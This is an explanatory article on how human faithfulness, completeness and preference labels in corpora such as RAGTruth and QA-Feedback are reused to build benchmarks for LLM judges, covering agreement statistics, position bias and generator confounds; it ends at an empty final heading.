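# Human faithfulness and preference labels in RAG and summarisation datasets, and their reuse in benchmarks for LLM judges

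## What the human labels record and how a judge is tested on them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using retrieved documents as well as what it learned in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) describes a system with two parts. A retriever searches a large collection of passages, in this case Wikipedia split into 21 million chunks of 100 words, and returns the few that best match the question. A generator, which is the language model, then writes a response based on the question and those passages. Summarisation is an older, similar task in which the model receives a document and writes a shorter text that keeps the important information. The passages or the document are called the source context. In both tasks, a reader needs to know whether the source context supports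 the response and whether the response leaves out anything important, and either failure can be hard to notice when the response is fluent.

People used to settle this by reading both texts and recording a verdict. LLM judges, which are large language models (LLMs) that grade the output of other models, now do much of this work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the practice. Its judges mainly used pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers to a question and picks the better one or declares a tie, and single-answer grading, in which the judge scores one answer. GPT-4 agreed with human votes on general chat answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This result may not carry over to responses based on a long document, because the judge has to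 check every statement against the source. Testing a judge on such responses requires a judge benchmark, which is a set of items with known verdicts. Existing human labels on older responses can supply those verdicts.

### Faithful, factual, complete, concise

A response is faithful if the source context supports every factual statement in it, and factual if every statement is true of the world. Take a short source text:

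*The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 as the entrance to the World's Fair in Paris. Its permit ran for 20 years. The city then kept the tower because it was useful for radio.*

The question is what the tower was first for and why Paris kept it. Three responses come apart as follows.

| Response | Faithful | Factual | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The tower served as the entrance to the 1889 World's Fair. | Yes | Yes | No, the reason for keeping it is missing |
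| B. The tower served as the entrance to the 1889 World's Fair. The city kept it for its use in radio. Gustave Eiffel's company built it. | No, the source does not mention the builder | Yes | Yes |
| C. The tower served as the entrance to the 1899 World's Fair. The city kept it for its use in radio. | No, the source gives 1889 | No | Yes |

Response B is troublesome because its last sentence adds material from outside the document. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls this an extrinsic hallucination, and calls a distortion of material inside the document an intrinsic one. In that paper's one-sentence news summaries, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong as well as unsupported. But the pretrained models in the study already had the highest share of true additions, so the figure is a poor guide to current generators.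 RAG systems also produce true additions. For example, on one dataset, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

The word "hallucination" adds to the confusion. It first meant content unsupported by the input, but *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how many later works came to use it for anything false about the world. The choice of meaning can greatly change how often a judge disagrees with human labels. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected human labels of factual correctness for 900 answers to open-domain questions, each with a short reference answer. They then ran LLM judges on the same answers with two prompts. When the prompt asked whether the reference supported the answer, GPT-5.4 disagreed with the human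 labels on 385 answers, and in 381 of those cases it labelled as a hallucination an answer that people had accepted. When the prompt asked about correctness, the disagreements fell to 123. For Claude Opus 4.7 they fell only from 127 to 112, so different judges can apply the same loosely worded criterion differently. RAG and summarisation evaluations usually target faithfulness, and response B fails on that criterion.

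A response is complete if it contains the important information that the question or document calls for, and concise if it contains little else. Judging either requires first deciding what is important. *UniSumEval* (2024), a labelled set of summaries, does this with a list of key facts that people have checked against the source. It defines faithfulness as the share of sentences that are "factually correct", completeness as the share of key facts that a reader can infer from the summary, and conciseness as the share of sentences that match at least one key fact. If the example has two key facts, the entrance and the radio, response A scores 1/1 for faithfulness, 1/2 for completeness and 1/1 for conciseness. In the same order, response B scores 2/3, 2/2 and 2/3, and response C scores 1/2, 2/2 and 2/2.

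A system that must keep to its source text should sometimes decline to answer. The Eiffel Tower text gives no visitor numbers, so the system should decline a question about them, even if the model could give the correct figure without the text. The test prompt in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tells the model to answer from the context alone and to reply "I don't know" if the context is insufficient. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example of a system that should have declined. Asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, it found passages about 2018 that didn't mention fundraising, and answered that the company had raised no funds. A refusal is also wrong if the passages contain the answer.

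These properties conflict, so a benchmark with a single winner for each pair has to rank them. ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs drawn from existing labels and model edits, puts correct refusal first, followed by faithfulness, completeness and conciseness (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Does Context Matter?*). By that order response A beats response B, though a reader who wanted to know why Paris kept the tower might well prefer B.

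### The forms a label takes

The most detailed human label is the marked span, where the annotator highlights the exact words that the source does not support and often adds the type of error. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators do this for each of 2,500 article-summary pairs. A less detailed label gives a verdict on each sentence, or on each claim after a program, or sometimes a person, splits the response into single statements. Claim verdicts can have more than two values. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts claims into those the passages entail, those they contradict, and those that are "ungrounded", meaning possibly true but not supported by the passages. A whole-response label gives one verdict for the full text, as in Valjakka and colleagues' 900 answers. A rating places the response on a scale, often from 1 to 7. All of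 these labels are pointwise, meaning that each concerns a single response.

Detailed labels can be converted into coarse ones, but not the reverse. A response with at least one marked span counts as unfaithful, but the label "unfaithful" does not show where the errors are or how many there are. Converting to coarse labels still involves choices, such as scoring by sentence. Response C has two sentences, one of which contains a wrong date, so it scores 1/2 for faithfulness. If the two sentences were joined with "and", the same content would score 0/1.

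To record a direct preference, the annotator compares two responses side by side and chooses one, or marks a tie if the form allows it. Unless the instructions fix a single criterion, the choice combines faithfulness, completeness, style and anything else the annotator considers into one judgement.

### Direct preferences and derived pairs

Pointwise labels can also yield pairs. If one response has no marked spans and another response to the same question has two, a benchmark builder can pair them and label the first more faithful. This is a derived pair, because no annotator compared the two responses. In the example, counting marked spans ranks A above B and C, which tie at one span each.

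*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether people's ratings of single responses imply the same preferences as their direct comparisons. It used 500 pairs of responses from an early instruction-following model. People rated each response on its own from 1 to 7 for overall quality, and people also compared the two responses in each pair directly. The preference implied by the ratings matched the direct one for only 40.6% of pairs. In about 45% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2% the two methods gave opposite winners. Where both methods gave a winner, it was the same one about two times in three.

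The ratings do not account for all of this gap, because people who do the same task also disagree. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth annotator's direct preferences with the majority of three others, giving half credit where only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scored in the same way, agreement between the ratings and the direct preferences is about 63%. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the gap is ordinary disagreement over responses of similar quality. The study concerned general quality, and a count of unsupported statements, which measures something narrower, may match direct preferences better or worse than these ratings do.

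Ratings and comparisons clearly differ in how they handle near-ties. Ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, as *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes, but they are inefficient at ordering items that are close together. LLM judges show a similar difference between the two methods. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave pairs of responses average scores that differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 on a 10-point scale, yet often named a winner when they saw both responses together. The usual precaution for pairs derived from ratings is to keep only responses that differ widely on the criterion in question, as Xu and colleagues did with the human labels they reused.

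Researchers reuse labels mostly because reading the sources takes so much time and effort. An annotator has to understand a long contract or medical article before comparing two answers about it. *LongEval* (2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that 119 included no human evaluation of such summaries; 20 papers explicitly called it expensive, difficult and time-consuming. Deriving pairs from existing labels produces more comparisons without more annotation. Six labelled responses to one source make up to 15 pairs, while collecting preferences directly would require 15 separate comparisons.

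### Measuring agreement and accuracy

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. It flatters a corpus in which one label dominates, because two people who both answer "faithful" nearly every time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the raw agreement and c is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label, then

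κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 responses. They agree that 85 are faithful and 5 are not, and they split over the other 10, five in each direction. Raw agreement is 90%. Each annotator said "faithful" 90 times, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. If they had instead agreed on 45 faithful and 45 unfaithful responses and split over the other 10 in the same way, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. A low kappa on a corpus with few errors therefore doesn't necessarily mean the annotators were careless.

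In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) describes several measures related to this one. Fleiss' kappa extends it to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated when some labels are missing, and on a rating scale it can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. Agreement figures for different units of text are not comparable. In RAGTruth, a corpus of 17,790 responses with marked hallucinations, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but on 78.8% of spans. James also stresses that high agreement does not make labels right, because annotators can share the same mistake. For example, two people who both take "supported" to mean "true" will both label response B faithful.

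Once the labels are fixed, the judge's verdicts can be scored against them. Plain accuracy has the same weakness as raw agreement. If 90 of 100 responses are faithful, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faithful responses that the judge passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it catches. The judge that passes everything gets 100% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as flipping a coin. The best judge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reached a balanced accuracy of 84% against human labels.

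For pairs, the simplest score is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the response that the labels favour. Random guessing scores 50%. Many judges tend to favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave three small models 1,120 pairs in both orders and measured how often the verdict on a pair changed with the order. The share was 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

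Zheng and colleagues' remedy was to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and to count a win only if the same answer won both times. Consistent accuracy, the main score in Xu and colleagues' benchmark, similarly gives the judge credit for a pair only if it picks the right response in both orders. A judge that makes a fresh random guess each time has a 1/2 probability of being right in each order, so the chance score is 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%.

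If the judge must always choose, consistent accuracy equals pairwise accuracy, averaged over both orders, minus half the share of pairs on which the choice changes with the order. This is because the judge is right in exactly one of the two orders on each of those pairs. A judge with 75% pairwise accuracy that switches on a quarter of the pairs therefore has a consistent accuracy of 62.5%. Random guessing gives a consistent accuracy of 25%, but a judge can score lower. One that always picks the first response has a pairwise accuracy of 50% and a consistent accuracy of zero. A judge that ignores the source and always picks the longer response scores 50% on both measures when length is unrelated to quality, which is well above chance for consistent accuracy.

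A judge can also switch its preference when the order of the responses stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two models judged the same comparison 50 times, and their preference flipped 13.6% of the time on average. Running each pair twice, once in each order, therefore cannot separate this noise from a bias towards the first or second response.

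## RAGTruth: marked hallucinations in 17,790 responses

RAGTruth is a corpus of language-model responses in which people have highlighted the words that the source does not support. Niu and colleagues built it to train and test hallucination detectors, which check a response against its source and flag unsupported content. It contains no direct preferences, but six models answered every input, so a benchmark builder can derive preference pairs from the highlighting. Xu and colleagues drew on RAGTruth for ContextualJudgeBench.

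### Inputs, generators and annotators

The corpus has 2,965 inputs from three tasks. The question-answering part has 989 everyday questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions, each with three retrieved passages. The data-to-text part has 1,033 restaurants and nightlife businesses from Yelp. The models received a structured record of each business, with details such as parking, WiFi and reservations, and up to three customer reviews, and had to write an overview of 100 to 200 words. The summarisation part has 943 news articles, 628 from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset and 315 more recent ones. Six models from 2023 wrote one response to each input: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, Meta's Llama-2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

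The prompts differed in how strictly they limited the model to the source. The question-answering prompt included an instruction to rely strictly on the passages and a fixed sentence for declining to answer. The data-to-text prompt included "Don't make up information", while the summarisation prompt contained only a request for a summary of limited length. The annotators still applied one standard to all three tasks, marking anything the source did not support.

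Niu and colleagues hired annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields through a professional vendor, at $25 an hour. The labels are pointwise, but annotators saw the source context and all six responses on the same page of the labelling tool. Two annotators labelled each response independently, and a third review followed where their labels differed considerably.

The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses, well above what chance would produce. The final labels flag 43.1% of all responses. If both annotators flagged at about that rate, chance agreement would be 0.431² + 0.569² ≈ 0.51, which puts kappa at about 0.83. Agreement on the exact spans was lower, at 78.8%, so the corpus is more reliable for deciding whether a response contains an error than for deciding where the error begins and ends.

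### Four types of hallucination and two flags

Annotators sorted each span into one of four types: evident conflict, subtle conflict, evident baseless information or subtle baseless information. A conflict contradicts the source, while baseless information adds something the source doesn't contain.

| Type | Source context | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The record lists reservations as false | The restaurant takes reservations |
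| Subtle conflict | The law covers "disparaging" trademarks | The law covers "disqualified" trademarks |
| Evident baseless information | The record lists takeout | The restaurant offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | A review praises the happy hour | Happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in question answering. The line between evident and subtle is hard to follow in places. The invented happy-hour times count as subtle, although they are as specific as the invented delivery service, which counts as evident. Another subtle example is the phrase "cooked onions" in a response whose source recipe calls for stirring in onions. These categories are therefore an uncertain basis for a benchmark that treats some errors as worse than others.

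Two further flags mark spans that may or may not count as hallucinations, depending on the application. The first, *implicit_true*, covers statements that may well be true but are not in the source, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. These are the extrinsic additions described in the previous section, like the builder's name in the Eiffel Tower example. Niu and colleagues counted them as hallucinations because RAG applications usually don't allow unsupported facts and models often get such details wrong. The flag applies to 1,928 of the 14,289 spans (13.5%) and is most common in question answering, where it applies to 846 of 2,927 spans (29%).

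The second flag, *due_to_null*, exists only in the data-to-text task. Some Yelp fields have the value "null", which means the information is missing. Models often treated it as "no" and wrote, for instance, that a restaurant had no outdoor seating. The annotators marked these statements as baseless, and they account for 1,642 (17.7%) of the task's spans. The prompt that produced the responses did not explain null, but Niu and colleagues did explain that it stands for an unknown value in the prompt they later used to test detectors on this task. A judge needs the same explanation, or it will reasonably disagree with the labels.

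### Rates by task and generator

Below, "flagged" responses have at least one marked span, and "clean" responses have none. These percentages, calculated from the counts in Niu and colleagues, show that the shares of flagged responses differ greatly.

| Generator | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summarisation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.9% | 28.1% | 7.8% | 13.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.6% | 26.3% | 5.7% | 13.5% |
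| Llama-2-70B | 32.4% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.3% | 95.2% | 31.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.6% | 86.0% | 46.0% | 61.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.2% | 92.7% | 65.4% | 65.9% |

The first figure in the table is slightly doubtful. The paper reports 48 flagged answers for GPT-4 in question answering, but its totals for the model and for the task add up only if the number is 42. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reused 5,767 of the 5,934 answers and reports a rate of 4.4% for GPT-4 over 961 answers, which also comes to 42. The calculations below use the published 48, and the difference hardly affects them.

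Annotators marked hallucinations in 68.6% of data-to-text responses, by far the highest rate of any task. Niu and colleagues put much of this down to models mishandling the structured records, especially opening times and attributes. The open-weight models almost never produced an overview without a hallucination.

### From six labelled responses to pairs

The builder sorts the six responses to an input into clean and flagged, forms all 15 possible pairs, and keeps those with one clean and one flagged response, naming the clean one as the winner. With c clean responses, this leaves c × (6 − c) pairs. For example, two clean and four flagged responses give 2 × 4 = 8 pairs. The other seven pairs are ties on this label, one between the two clean responses and six among the flagged ones. An input yields at most nine pairs, from three clean and three flagged responses, and none if all six responses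 are clean or all six are flagged.

The two flags change which pairs exist. Suppose that the record of an invented restaurant has a null value for WiFi, lists reservations as false and does not mention payment. Six models describe it, and the annotators mark these spans:

| Response | Marked spans |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | None |
| C | "no WiFi" (*due_to_null*) |
| D | "accepts credit cards" (*implicit_true*) |
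| E | "takes reservations" |
| F | "takes reservations"; "no WiFi" (*due_to_null*) |

The builder can count every span or ignore those with one or both flags:

| Rule | Clean | Flagged | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every span | A, B | C, D, E, F | 8 |
| Ignore *due_to_null* | A, B, C | D, E, F | 9 |
| Ignore *implicit_true* | A, B, D | C, E, F | 9 |
| Ignore both | A, B, C, D | E, F | 8 |

The first and last rules each produce eight pairs but share only four (A and B, each paired with E and F). Two benchmarks built from the same labels could therefore be the same size but differ in half their items.

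Ignoring a flag can remove a pair or create one, but it can't reverse a winner, because the winner is a clean response with no spans to lose. Ranking responses by their number of spans would also order flagged responses against each other, which in the example adds three pairs, with C, D and E each beating F. But under that rule, ignoring a flag can reverse a winner. A response with three *due_to_null* spans would lose to a response with one outright contradiction if every span counted, and would win if those three did not. Counting spans also partly favours shorter responses, since Niu and colleagues found that the average number of hallucinations rose with response length.

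The real data contain a reversal of this kind between whole models. In data-to-text writing, whether GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-turbo is more faithful depends on how one reads an empty field. Annotators flagged 290 overviews by GPT-4 and 272 by GPT-3.5-turbo, so GPT-4 looks slightly worse. But 209 of GPT-4's 354 spans carry the *due_to_null* flag, against 69 of GPT-3.5-turbo's 384. Without those spans, GPT-4 has 145 left, so at most 145 of its overviews are still flagged. GPT-3.5-turbo loses only 69 spans, so at least 203 of its overviews are still flagged.

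A response counts as clean if the annotators marked nothing in it. A short answer that omits half of what the question asks can therefore beat a full answer with one wrong detail. So can a needless refusal, because it contains no factual statement to mark. The pairs test faithfulness, so a benchmark builder who also wants the winner to be a good answer needs completeness labels from another source.

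### The generator confound

Each model wrote one response per input, so derived pairs normally set one generator against another. The annotators flagged some generators far more often than others, and a judge can therefore score well by recognising which model wrote which response. Take GPT-4 and Llama-2-7B on the 989 questions, with 48 and 510 flagged answers. If errors are independent, the expected number of questions on which GPT-4 is clean and Llama-2-7B is flagged is

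941 × 510 / 989 ≈ 485,

and the expected number with the opposite result is

48 × 479 / 989 ≈ 23.

GPT-4 wins about 485 of 508 pairs, or 95% (with 42 flagged answers it would win 96%). A judge that always prefers the answer in GPT-4's style would score 95% without reading the passages. Presenting each pair in both orders would not reveal this bias, because order doesn't change the answers' style, so the judge's consistent accuracy would also be 95%.

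The two models' errors are probably not independent, since poor passages can mislead both. This shared difficulty pushes GPT-4's win rate above 95%, but it matters little. Each question on which both models are flagged reduces both the 510 and the 48 by one. If the two were never flagged on the same question, GPT-4 would win 510 of 558 pairs, or 91%. If Llama-2-7B were flagged every time GPT-4 was, GPT-4 would win all 462 remaining pairs.

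The same arithmetic for all 15 pairings of the six generators gives about 6,300 question-answering pairs. OpenAI models win about 91% of their pairs against open-weight models. Always picking the response from the generator with the lower flagging rate would be right in about 76% of all 6,300 pairs, which makes 76% a more sensible baseline for such a test than the 50% of random guessing. The problem is worse in data-to-text writing, where GPT-4 wins 98% of its pairs against Llama-2-13B by the same calculation.

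A judge could exploit the patterns in these figures, and work on detectors suggests that this risk is real. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) examined a signal that some detectors use, an outside language model's uncertainty about each next word, by comparing hallucinated with supported text in responses to the same query. The gap in uncertainty was 0.295 when the two responses came from different generators and 0.090 when they came from the same one, so much of the apparent signal reflected the generators' style. In contrast, the gap in a separate model's estimate of whether the source contradicted the text was larger within generators (0.052) than across them (0.002). The comparison within generators rests on only 69 queries.

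Shen encountered the confound using a different method, which links each sentence of an answer to the passages that resemble it and treats unlinked sentences as suspect. Clean answers scored slightly better than flagged ones for the Llama-2 models, as intended, but slightly worse for GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral-7B. Shen interprets this as a difference in how the model families hallucinate. For example, one flagged GPT-4 answer closely followed the wording of the passages and received the top score. The evidence for GPT-4 is limited, however, because its 146 test answers include only about six flagged ones if the overall rate holds for them.

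A difference in how the score was calculated for the two groups is a simpler explanation for Shen's pooled result. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flagged answer looks more suspect than a randomly chosen clean one, with 0.5 for chance. It was 0.524 within the Llama-2 group, 0.509 within the other group, and 0.556 for all answers together. When Shen reversed the score for the second group, the pooled figure rose to 0.669. The reversal cannot have helped much within either group, because the method was close to guessing in both. Most of the gain must come from comparisons between the groups, and a score calculated differently for each group can separate them by model family alone.

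One remedy is to pair generators with similar hallucination rates. Niu and colleagues did this in an experiment that amounts to a pairwise test. They used a Llama-2-13B model trained on RAGTruth to detect hallucinated spans in two responses to each of 450 test inputs, and chose the response with fewer detected spans. For Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, 51.8% and 57.6% of all test responses were flagged, compared with 41.1% of the chosen responses. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the rates were 9.3% and 10.9%, compared with 5.6% for the chosen responses. Always choosing the better generator would have given rates of 51.8% and 9.3%, so the detector was finding differences between individual responses.

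Another remedy is to keep an equal number of wins for each model. A judge that relied on style would then score 50%, but only about 46 of the 508 pairs between GPT-4 and Llama-2-7B would remain, 23 won by each.

### What re-annotation found

Two later projects rechecked RAGTruth's test responses and found many more unsupported statements than the original annotators had marked, even though those annotators had agreed closely with each other.

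The first is RAGTruth++, which Blue Guardrails released on Hugging Face as *ragtruth-plus-plus*. It covers 408 question-answering and summarisation responses from the test set. Two annotators reviewed them independently, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865 (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *RT4CHART*), or from 0.2 to 2.1 per response. This tenfold increase should not be extrapolated to the whole corpus, because the original annotators had marked unusually few spans in these 408 responses. Across all of RAGTruth's question-answering and summarisation responses, they marked 0.43 spans per response, twice the rate in this subset.

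The second is RAGTruth-Enhance, which Yu and colleagues made to test their own detector. It covers 2,675 test responses from all three tasks. An LLM auditor judged every response, and the team reopened only the 1,546 (58%) on which the auditor disagreed with the original annotation. Two authors reviewed each of these independently and settled their differences by discussion. The other 1,129 kept their old labels. In a random check of 70 of those, more than 98% were found to be correct, though a sample that small cannot rule out a true error rate of around 5%.

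Yu and colleagues report 1.68 times as many "hallucination cases" as in the original labels and 3.1 times as many spans. A case appears to be a response with at least one marked span. The reviewers marked spans in 676 responses that previously had none. If those responses account for the whole increase in cases, the number of cases rose from roughly 1,000 to 1,670, or from 37% to 62% of the set. The reviewers added 3,540 spans, many of them in responses that already had one.

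Some of the additions are plain errors that the first annotators missed. One article reported an illness among 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the summary gave "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another named a plaintiff as Joe Doe, and the model wrote John Doe. Other additions depend on how strictly one reads the source. For example, one source called a country the easiest place from which to enter another, and the response called it a "common route". Yu and colleagues class 39% of the new spans as unsupported generalisations and 18% as inferences stated as fact, and careful readers can easily disagree about both categories. The higher counts therefore reflect both missed errors and a stricter standard, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

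The protocol leaves two further doubts. The new labels omit any errors that both the original annotators and the auditor missed, so they favour judges that detect the same errors as the auditor. The paper also gives the same number, 1,546, for the responses that the auditor flagged and for those whose final labels differ from the originals. If both figures are correct, the reviewers changed the labels of every response they reopened, and the auditor never raised a false alarm.

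Even so, judging by the re-annotations, GPT-4-turbo was probably right about some of the responses that the original results counted as false alarms. Niu and colleagues had found that it flagged 97.9% of the responses that people had flagged, but that people had flagged only 46.9% of the responses it flagged, and only 31.5% in summarisation. They concluded that the model could not identify hallucinations reliably.

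Missed errors affect derived pairs most when they are in responses that counted as clean. In the restaurant example, if a reviewer finds an error in B, B's four wins become ties and A gains a win over B. That leaves five pairs, four of them from the original eight. A benchmark that kept the old labels would still mark judges wrong on some of the pairs that should now be ties, which limits the score a perfect judge could reach. Yu and colleagues do not break the new spans down by generator, so it is unclear whether the missed errors were concentrated in the OpenAI models' fluent answers. If they were, the generator confound would be partly a product of the labelling.

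### Coarse spans and newer generators

In *ENOKI*, Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026) make a different complaint, that the marked spans can be too long. They describe a summary of an article about Waze, Google's traffic app. The article said that ambush attacks were the leading cause of felonious deaths of police officers on duty, but the summary said that Waze was. The annotators marked the whole 118-character sentence, where Rykov and colleagues would mark only the word "Waze". A detector that marked only that word would score badly on overlap with the human span.

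Their alternative measure counts a predicted span as correct if it lies entirely inside a human one. This no longer penalises a detector for marking a narrower span than the annotators did, but it is lenient. A detector that highlighted only the word "the" in the same sentence would also get credit. The annotators' choice is not obviously wrong either, because the sentence as a whole is false and deleting it would be as good a repair as replacing its subject. Most spans are much shorter. Itkin found a median length of 5 words and a mean of 9.4, with 9.2% of spans longer than 20.

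Coarse spans do not affect pairs of one clean and one flagged response, because a response is flagged whether the annotator marked one word or a whole sentence. They do matter if a benchmark builder ranks responses by the amount of marked text, and they can distort a ranking by number of spans when one broad span covers two separate errors.

The age of the generators is harder to work around. All six date from 2023, and current models may make fewer and different mistakes. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) extended the corpus with responses from Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are newer but still well behind the models of 2026. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, rather than people, labelled these responses using RAGTruth's own detection prompt. The team also dropped one duplicate source text from the summarisation training set.

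Bar-Shalom and colleagues then checked the first ten test examples for each model and task, a total of 90 responses with 220 marked spans. The summarisation labels were mostly right. For instance, the labelling model correctly marked an invented claim that an airline employee had been working overtime. It left 17 of 30 summaries unmarked. In the other two tasks, it often marked statements that the source supported, such as a restaurant's free WiFi and outdoor seating, which the record listed, and ingredients that appeared in the recipe. The team judged the labels accurate enough for training a detector.

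They are less suitable for pairs. In the checked sample, the labelling model flagged 28 of 30 question-answering responses and all 30 data-to-text responses, which leaves few or no clean responses to serve as the winner in a pair. Adding the new responses to the old ones would create more pairs, but a human-labelled answer from 2023 would often beat a newer answer merely because the newer one had a stricter labeller.

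## QA-Feedback, LFQA and LFRQA: errors and preferences in long answers

RAGTruth's highlighting shows whether an answer contains unsupported statements, but not whether it covers the question. Three corpora of paragraph-length answers help to assess coverage. For QA-Feedback, people marked several kinds of error in model answers. For LFQA, experts chose between two answers and explained their choice. For LFRQA, people wrote answers from several documents, and a companion project, RAG-QA Arena, compared model answers with these human-written ones.

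### QA-Feedback: separate marks for separate faults

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model learns more from marked errors than from overall preferences. They built QA-Feedback from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and paired each question with relevant Wikipedia passages. They first trained T5-large, a small model by current standards, on 1,000 human-written answers. The model then answered another 2,853 training questions and 500 development questions, and workers marked the errors in one answer to each question.

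The team recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and selected 15 from about 70 people who took a test on five sample questions. The 15 workers highlighted errors in each answer, noted any passage sentences whose content was missing from it, and wrote a corrected version. The agreement figures below come from a subset of 300 answers, each marked by two workers.

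| Fault | Frequency | Unit compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | 76% of highlighted errors | Part of a sentence | 83% |
| Facts that the passages contradict or do not support | 24% of highlighted errors | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | 75% of answers | Whole answer | 85% |

Agreement on irrelevance and on missing information is similar after correcting for chance. If both workers called 75% of answers incomplete, they would agree on 62.5% by chance, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. In the training data, close to half of the sentence parts contained irrelevant or repetitive text. At that rate, chance agreement is about 50%, so 83% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.66. Workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended.

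Two of the instructions affect what the labels mean. Workers did not check facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant or repetitive, so a sentence labelled irrelevant could also be false. They also saw ASQA's human-written answer, to help them interpret the question as its author had. That answer usually includes background, which influenced what workers labelled as missing information. For example, asked when the Rams football team went to St Louis, ChatGPT gave the year and the dates of the team's stay. Wu and colleagues found such answers mostly concise and factual, but lacking the background needed to clear up the ambiguity. An LLM judge given only the question and the passages could reasonably consider the same answer complete.

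### One answer, three kinds of pair

Each fault is marked separately, so a single answer can supply pairs for three criteria. The following example adapts a question from the corpus about who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. According to the passages, Robert Borden retired that year, and his successor, Arthur Meighen, lost the 1921 election. Version 0 is an invented model output, and each later version fixes one more fault.

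| Version | Text | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arthur Meighen was prime minister from 1920 to 1926. He was the first prime minister born after Confederation. | None |
| 1 | Arthur Meighen was prime minister from 1920 to 1921. He was the first prime minister born after Confederation. | Wrong date |
| 2 | Robert Borden was prime minister until 1920. Arthur Meighen followed, from 1920 to 1921. He was the first prime minister born after Confederation. | Missing information |
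| 3 | Robert Borden was prime minister until 1920. Arthur Meighen followed, from 1920 to 1921. | Irrelevant sentence |

Version 1 is more faithful than version 0, version 2 is more complete than version 1, and version 3 is more concise than version 2. The versions in each pair differ in only one respect, so a correct verdict is good evidence that the judge applied the right criterion. However, the workers wrote only version 3, the fully corrected text. It is clearly better than version 0, but a judge could choose it for its faithfulness, completeness or conciseness.

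A benchmark builder can avoid this by selecting answers that have only one kind of fault, but that leaves far fewer answers to choose from. For example, both responses in a conciseness pair should be complete, and only about a quarter of the 3,353 marked answers are. ContextualJudgeBench uses QA-Feedback for all three criteria. For each criterion, Xu, Bansal and colleagues chose a response without the relevant kind of error as the winner and a response with it as the loser.

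Workers checked for irrelevance before falsehood, so a false but irrelevant sentence may be marked only as irrelevant. If one answer contains such a sentence and another has a sentence marked as false, the first wins a faithfulness pair based on factual marks alone, although the pair should be a tie. Wu and colleagues avoided a similar problem when training an error detector by leaving out sentences marked only as irrelevant. A benchmark builder could likewise restrict the winners to answers without irrelevance marks. Conciseness pairs are less affected, because removing an irrelevant sentence also removes any falsehood in it, so the winner stays the same.

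The line between useful background and irrelevant detail is also unclear. Wu and colleagues examined 20 cases in which their relevance detector's labels differed from the workers', and all 20 concerned background information. When they gave relevance less weight in training, the model's answers became almost 50% longer and scored higher on facts and completeness, but lower on relevance. Workers giving an overall preference therefore have to weigh conflicting criteria against each other.

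### Marked errors and overall preferences

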